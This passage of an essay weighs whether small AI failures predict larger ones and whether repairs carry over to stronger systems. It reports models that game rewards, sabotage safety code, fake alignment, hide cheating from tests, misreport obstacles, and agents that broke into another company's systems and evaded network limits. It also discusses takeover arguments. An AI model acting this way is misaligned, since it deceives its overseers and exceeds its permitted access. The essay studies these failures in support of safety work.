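2. They trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that were vulnerable to those cheats.
3. They tested how its behaviour in unrelated situations changed as it learned to cheat.

The model's misbehaviour rose sharply at about the point where it learned to cheat. Without being trained to do so, it cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developer's goals and, in one test, tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

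Ordinary safety training on chats made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. Three other measures worked better:

- preventing the model from cheating during training;
- making the safety training more varied;
- inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting.

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model that it may cheat, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time. A likely reason is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to treat its cheating as rule-breaking.

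Anthropic chose tasks that the model could cheat on and told it how. The experiment therefore shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this would happen by accident.

### Replications and doubts

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described how, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The four worst runs had misalignment rates of between 4% and 6.4%, averaged over all the tests. In another version, the models learned about the cheats from invented documents. One small model then framed an innocent colleague in 65% of the runs of one test. The largest model never learned to cheat in that version.

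*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Misalignment rose when the model learned to cheat, but inoculation prompting kept it close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat. The British team had found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, and nobody has explained the difference.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. Once it learned to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated views may therefore poorly predict how it will behave after further training.

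Other researchers question how misalignment is measured. Most studies have a second AI model judge whether each answer is misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, varied the judge and the scoring rules for the same set of answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but odd material. The share of its coherent answers that counted as misaligned was 5.88% after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Rates of a few per cent, like those in the British replication, are therefore hard to interpret without a control. The British team's controls were models given the same training without the chance to cheat, and one of these also became slightly more misaligned.

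A single misalignment rate can also hide what has changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours got worse, and that a loss of ability can look like a change in values. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with bad financial advice. Forty examples of good advice seemed to correct it quickly and durably, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, further bad advice could misalign the model again.

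In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the most useful challenge to the early-warning argument. Before training a model on harmful examples, they measured how close 822 test prompts were to those examples in the model's internal representations. After training, they had a judge score how harmful the model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. They grouped up to 20 prompts at a time, which smooths out noise, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well.

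Li and colleagues present evidence that a narrow fault in a model spreads most to situations that resemble the one where it began, and they argue that harmful training does not give the model a completely new, evil character. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests would then be more likely to deceive a customer about code than to give a patient bad medical advice. This supports a limited version of the second premise, in which small failures are mainly early warnings of larger failures in similar situations.

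### What an injury count missed at Texas City

Even if causes persist and spread, small failures may not come before large ones. The idea that they do owes much to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931, he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing minor accidents would prevent deaths in the same proportion.

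Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check the ratio. They also argue that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Heinrich's ratio applied to accidents of the same kind, which is easy to forget when a company adds all its accidents together.

BP's Texas City refinery had a low rate of personal injuries before March 2005, when workers overfilled a tower while restarting a processing unit. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the low injury rate had misled BP about the risk of a major accident. Injury rates mostly reflect hazards such as falls, which have little to do with the pressure in a tower.

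An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor accidents a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. It also has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would kill 15 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year from minor accidents and 0.15 from explosions. Halving minor accidents would reduce total expected deaths by only about 3%.

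There were relevant warnings at Texas City. The Board counted eight earlier releases of flammable material from the same stack between 1994 and 2004, but BP had paid more attention to injuries, which were easier to count. A developer could make a similar mistake by focusing on a fall in factual errors while its agents were finding new ways to access the internet.

### Failures with no small version

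Some large failures may not be preceded by smaller ones. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same model to check prescriptions, and an update makes it miss a dangerous combination of drugs. The fault would reach every hospital on the same day, whereas a fault in software used by only one hospital would harm few patients. Years of good records from individual hospitals would not reveal this risk, because it comes from their dependence on one supplier.

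A small version of a larger failure may also exist without showing up in answers to ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the model had to answer in a format that resembled the code.

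Inoculation prompting can also leave behind triggers for misalignment. In some models trained this way, misalignment returned in response to harmless instructions, including one that told the model to be truthful. It was usually less frequent than in models trained without inoculation prompting, so the treatment still helped, but a clean result on standard questions did not show that the misalignment was gone.

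METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

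This reasoning can sound as if no result would count as good news. But it makes sense if the usual test can't distinguish a cure from concealment. Suppose that a developer's repair has a 70% chance of having stopped the cheating and a 30% chance of having only hidden it. A model that no longer cheats passes the test 95% of the time, and one that hides its cheating passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the cheating is hidden is

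(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 29%

The developer has learned almost nothing from the pass. If a better test caught hidden cheating half the time, a pass would lower the probability to 18%. Seeing fewer small failures is reassuring only to the extent that the tests could have found hidden ones.

### Would people recognise a warning?

A warning also has to persuade people. In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discusses a 1960s experiment in which smoke entered a room where people were filling in forms. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. People look to others to decide whether something is an emergency, and a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave.

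Yudkowsky argues that no event will convince everyone that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is close. Even experts can misjudge how close a technology is. Wilbur Wright reportedly thought in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but he flew in 1903. Yudkowsky expects that after each new advance, respectable people will still be able to say that the important step is far off, so those who wait for general agreement will wait too long.

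The essay is about when such AI will arrive, but its argument also applies to failures. After the Hugging Face breach, nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, but people disagreed about what it meant. OpenAI shut down the research model, while a California official said that the event did not meet the state's reporting threshold. One can describe the breach as a sign that agents are escaping control or as the result of a badly built test with its safeguards switched off, and both descriptions are partly true.

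But people can act without general agreement. OpenAI did not need anyone else's consent to pause its training. The lack of a fire alarm matters more for measures that need many parties to act together, such as a law or a pause that binds every developer.

### Normalisation of deviance

An organisation can also see a warning clearly and get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets since 1981. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made similar damage seem normal, and then slightly worse damage. Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed their own rules,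 which is why it was so hard for the people involved to notice that they were accepting greater risks.

OpenAI's main failure before the breach was poor communication. Its decision to continue testing despite several warnings resembles NASA's conduct, but some of the warnings at OpenAI never reached the leaders responsible for responding, whereas NASA's engineers had discussed the damaged seals for years.

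The UK AI Security Institute fits Vaughan's description better, because it judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for weaker models and kept giving agents that access long afterwards.

Developers responded after the incidents became public. OpenAI paused training, later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and adopted a rule that staff should stop a suspicious run unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. This rule reverses the burden of proof from the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers felt they had to prove the shuttle unsafe. Anthropic cut off internet access in its internal evaluations. A company that had come to see such failures as normal would be very unlikely to have taken such disruptive steps.

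The evidence of drift since then is weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and OpenAI released it anyway. The difference may have been small enough to justify the release. But if each version is a little less honest than the last, and the company compares each one only with its predecessor, standards can fall a long way without anyone deciding to lower them. A fixed limit, set before testing, would prevent that.

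The US government has relied on voluntary reporting, a weak response to a known danger. But it at least classifies the failures as control incidents in its guidance, even when nobody is hurt, rather than treating them as normal.

On the whole, people heeded the warnings of 2026 much more after an outsider had been harmed than before. A few months is too short a time to tell whether the new caution will last. Whether the fixes will work on more capable systems is a separate question.

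### Which failures are informative?

A small failure is informative about a larger one if both have the same cause and only access, scale or luck limited the damage. For example, an agent that mistakenly deletes a test database could delete a live one with the same command. A small failure is much less informative if the larger one would require a different cause, or an ability or tendency that the system did not show in the small one.

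| Present failure | Larger failure it helps to predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets onto the internet without permission | Break-ins by agents with similar training and tasks | How often agents do this in ordinary work |
| An agent deletes a customer's database | Larger losses wherever agents can delete data | Whether an agent would cause damage to reach a goal |
| A model cheats on a coding test | False success in work that is hard to check | Whether the model would seek power |
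| A chatbot flatters its users | The same harm among more users, or bad advice to people with more influence | Whether an agent would respect its permissions |
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | The death of a child at a bus stop | How safe the car is elsewhere |
| A lawyer files a motion with invented citations | Errors in other work that people do not check | Whether an agent would resist its operator |

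The table omits the yearly number of AI incidents because that number, like BP's injury rate, mixes unrelated hazards. Invented test scenarios are more useful, but they mainly show that a behaviour is possible. They become stronger evidence when the same behaviour appears in ordinary use, as it did when Claude obtained Georgia's vote counts without paying.

Finding no failures is less informative than finding some. A developer that sees no cheating by its model may have eliminated it, made it harder to detect or looked in the wrong place. Even a complete record of small failures cannot rule out a danger that arises only when thousands of organisations depend on one model.

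Developers could test the early-warning argument by writing down, after each incident, which larger failure they would expect if nothing changed and how likely it was within a year. Recording predictions in advance matters because warnings are easy to find once the larger failure has happened. METR's finding in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often looks in hindsight like a warning of the July breach, but nobody has counted the cases in which a model cheated on a test and nothing worse followed.

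## Will repairs made today work on stronger systems?

After the failures of 2025 and 2026, developers adopted technical fixes, such as training methods that make a model cheat or flatter less. Developers and governments also introduced new institutions and practices, including reporting rules, outside investigations and staff with the authority to stop a run. And they learned more about how failures arise, for example that impossible tasks lead agents to look for ways to cheat.

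A technical fix is made for a particular model and may stop working when the developer trains the next one. A rule about who can stop a test can remain useful through many models, although following it may take too long once agents act faster. Knowledge of what causes failures may stay useful longest, but engineers have to turn it into a new fix each time.

### The near-term and long-term debate

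Researchers who study the harms of AI have long been divided between those who work on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and those who work on long-term ones, such as AI with superhuman abilities. Relations have sometimes been bitter, and Sætra describes some AI ethicists as outraged by the attention given to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects).

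Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sets of concerns are connected. Today's policies, research directions and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on present harms could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who work on long-term concerns. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, had already proposed that both groups work on researchers' social norms, safer designs and policy.

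Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to the labels themselves, which they say run together four separate questions:

- Capabilities: does the work concern present systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern effects now or far in the future?
- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the work cover harm of every size or only the largest?

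The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two really disagreed about how important and practical it was to work on the risk now.

These distinctions also help with repairs, because repairing a present failure can have long-lasting effects. However, *Link and commentary on Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether injustices from current algorithms would have irreversible effects on inequality. The case for lasting effects is stronger for institutions such as NASA's reporting system for pilots, which now collects reports from crews of aircraft that did not exist when it opened.

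Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that the two groups cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but not on why. This makes sense when a disagreement looks impossible to resolve soon and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 arms control treaty by agreeing on concrete goals. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost a chance to influence policy.

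Incident reporting suits such an agreement, since one person may want it to help present victims and another to warn of agents escaping control. But Stix and Maas caution that these agreements can break down unexpectedly or settle on principles too vague to act on, and both could happen with reporting. Almost everyone can agree that companies should report serious incidents, but California's definition would probably exclude a single suicide linked to a chatbot. People who want reporting for different reasons therefore still have to agree on which incidents count.

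### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Most arguments about existential risk concern a sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

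Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which no single AI system is powerful enough to take over the world. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals a way to attack infrastructure, and automation has put many people out of work. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets crash, distrust prevents governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

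Small harms can matter more together than apart. Suppose a hospital group can repair ten faulty computer systems a month. It can keep up with nine failures a month, but with eleven, the backlog grows by one system each month. If a cyberattack comes after two years, 24 systems are already out of action. Preventing one failure a month would have avoided the whole backlog.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as shown by how quickly disruption spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly but weak evidence for irreversible collapse, because most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but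 leaves identifying critical thresholds to later research.

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, a repair can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if it does not work on stronger systems, because it reduces the damage that present systems do to society. But the scenario relies heavily on criminals, hostile states and mass unemployment, so preventing unintended failures would deal with only part of it.

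### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic about learning from use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will remain in control. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI pursues the wrong goal with disastrous results, a speculative risk. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is.

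They argue mainly that unsafe systems will fail early, when little is at stake. Before an organisation lets an AI system make important decisions, the system has to prove reliable in less important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

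The Hugging Face breach exposes a weakness in this argument. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, though nobody had decided to trust them with that access. Giving a system more access as it earns trust protects people only if the system can't take access it hasn't been given.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that most defences should be outside the model, in better-protected infrastructure and ordinary security, so that safety does not depend on the model behaving well. They call the broader aim resilience, which means limiting the harm from a shock and recovering from it. The breach partly supports them, since Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut the agents off before OpenAI knew about it.

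They also sort resilience measures by whether they would help if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. Early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting would help either way. Releasing open models would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This is a useful test for repairs made today.

It is less clear whether governments will pay for resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say the obstacle is the difficulty of ordinary policymaking. Resilience requires laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They think restrictions on powerful models can delay wide access by at most a few months, because competitors catch up.

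*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first and still become unlike those of any earlier technology. Its author nevertheless thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind.

### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest case against transfer in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

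1. Engineers usually make a technology safe by trial and error, which works only if they survive the errors.
2. Developers can therefore refine their safety methods only on AI systems too weak to cause a disaster.
3. A system that is strong enough to overpower humanity will be in a situation that no weaker system was ever in.
4. If the methods fail on that system, nobody will be able to correct them.

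Yudkowsky and Soares compare the move to stronger systems to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but once it is in space they can't reach it to fix a fault the tests missed. Their argument is compatible with repairs working well today. A method could succeed on 20 models in a row and fail on the next because that model was the first with a realistic chance of getting away with disobedience.

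The best reply is that progress comes in small steps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the strongest safe model should be good evidence about the first dangerous one. Developers can also test a model in a simulation where it seems to have a chance to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI helps detect deception as well as commit it, and that defenders can look inside a model.

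These replies help, but recent experience weakens them. Models increasingly recognise tests, so a simulated opportunity may not show what they would do with a real one. Even a small upgrade can make behaviour worse, as happened between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

The methods would also have to work more than once. Suppose developers build 50 systems capable of causing a disaster, and each has a 99% chance of being safe. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 50 are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

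The objection is weak for most of the harm AI causes now. When a chatbot flatters its users or an agent deletes a database, the harm to the people affected may be permanent, but the developer can still repair the system and try again. The objection applies to systems that could prevent their own correction, and nobody has yet built one. A long record of successful repairs can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect many of today's repairs to work on today's systems.

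### Repairs that only remove symptoms

A more ordinary worry is that developers fix the behaviour that embarrassed them and leave its cause in place. OpenAI closed the route its agents had used to reach the internet in early July 2026, and within days the agents found another. A patch can still prevent some harm while engineers look for the cause. To find out whether it does more than that, developers have to test the model in situations the patch wasn't designed for.

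A stronger system may score better on a safety test for reasons unrelated to the repair. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on AI safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the computing power used in training. For example, a model that has learned more facts will score higher on an honesty test made up of factual questions, even if it is no less likely to lie. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

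This finding could also be good news, because if a failure disappears as models become more capable, stronger systems will need less repair. Many factual errors may disappear this way. But o3 cheated even though it could recognise that its plan went against the user's intention, so greater ability does not remove every failure. The fairest test of a repair is to compare the same model with and without it.

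### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made this comparison in August, in a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures: sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, hidden uncertainty, and giving in to jailbreaks or prompt injection. For each failure, the process was as follows:

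1. Four agents survey earlier research.
2. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy the answers of a stronger model.
4. The method trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the result, and the researchers use the scores to choose their next methods, for up to 48 hours.

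The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%, so it scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which penalises a method that works on only some of the benchmarks. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.62 but a geometric mean of 0.34. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

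For each of the ten failures, the top method raised the scores it was aimed at and also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The models usually behaved better in conversations run by the auditing tool Petri, too. But when the researchers aimed at only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A developer who tunes a repair to a single test is therefore likely to get a fix that works only on that test.

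The repairs also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is direct but limited evidence of transfer. Chen and colleagues repeated the training method on each larger model. They did not test whether a repaired model stays repaired after extensive further training on other tasks, a common way to make a model more capable. The target models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

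In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best needed only about 2,400 training examples and brought the model's score in a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose its solutions, so the comparison probably makes its best solution look better than it is.

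The automated researchers also did better than human experts. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the best automated method did better on all seven. But the comparison was uneven, because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts.

A monitor found cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The true number of cheating attempts may be higher, because Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases.

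*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why success on such problems may not extend to harder ones. Much safety research involves judgements that people find hard to check, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer could then become confident in an unsafe system, even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing failures with public benchmarks. They acknowledge that their method cannot be applied when a failure is unknown or has no benchmark, and that some failures may appear only in agents that work for days.

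### What has carried over so far

The evidence on technical fixes is mixed. Chen and colleagues found methods that work on somewhat larger models, at least for failures that people can already measure. But in released models, improvements in one version have sometimes disappeared in the next. Monitoring may also get harder. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. Developers should expect to repeat their tests and repairs for every version.

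Limits outside the model have a better chance of lasting. A network that allows connections only to a few approved addresses does not depend on the model's honesty. A more capable agent may still find a hole in it, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so engineers have to keep strengthening such limits too.

Institutions can also keep working after a model is replaced, but they have to keep up with the new model's speed. OpenAI allows an hour for deciding whether to stop a suspicious run. Agents can already take hundreds of actions in that time, and later agents that work ten times as fast could take thousands. OpenAI could keep its rule that staff stop a run when in doubt, but it would have to shorten the deadline or let software make the first decision.

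Knowledge of what causes failures has the longest record of applying to stronger systems. Researchers learned from the boat-racing agent in 2016 that a system can exploit a reward that measures the wrong thing, and this still explains part of the cheating by coding models ten years later. But engineers can know that a reward is flawed without knowing how to build a better one.

### Do distant risks take attention from present ones?

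Even if one repair can serve both purposes, talk of future catastrophe might distract people from present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whether or not they had seen those headlines.

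This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But reading a headline takes little effort, and people can worry about two things at once. A legislature has limited time, and a safety team that spends a month on one problem can't spend that month on another. The experiments did not measure how officials or companies choose which problems to work on.

In a 2018 article for the Future of Life Institute, Viktoriya Krakovna wrote that immediate and longer-term AI safety work competed little for money or talent, because funding for both was growing and they attracted different people. That view was reasonable when few people worked on advanced AI, but it fits 2026 less well, because the same companies and government offices now have to deal with both chatbots that harm users and agents that break into other companies. Work that helps with both problems, such as keeping better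 incident records, avoids much of this competition.

### Learning from use as an excuse for early release

Tests miss failures that appear only with real users, so developers can argue, with some justification, that releasing a system early is good for safety because they learn from its use. But a company also earns money from an early release, which gives it a reason to overestimate what it will learn. The users who encounter the failures bear much of the harm.

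A developer rarely needs a full release to learn how often something goes wrong. A full release produces 100 times as many conversations and failures as a release to 1% of users, but it makes the developer's estimate only ten times as precise, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations. A small release followed by a wider one gives the developer most of the information that an immediate full release would, and a chance to correct the fault in between.

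Developers also learn nothing about a problem from a system's use if nobody is looking for it, as OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. A developer that defends an early release as a way to learn should be able to say beforehand what it hopes to find out, how it will measure that, and what result would make it withdraw the system.

The experience of self-driving car companies suggests that developers can learn from use without rushing to release. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Waymo, which they describe as conservative in its deployment, had a better safety record than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. They think Waymo's caution helped it to succeed, though a comparison of a few companies can't prove this. They also warn that the pressure to be safe was too weak in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Harm from a chatbot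 that encourages a delusion over several months may be similarly hard to trace, so a developer could release such a system early, learn little about the harm and lose few customers because of it.
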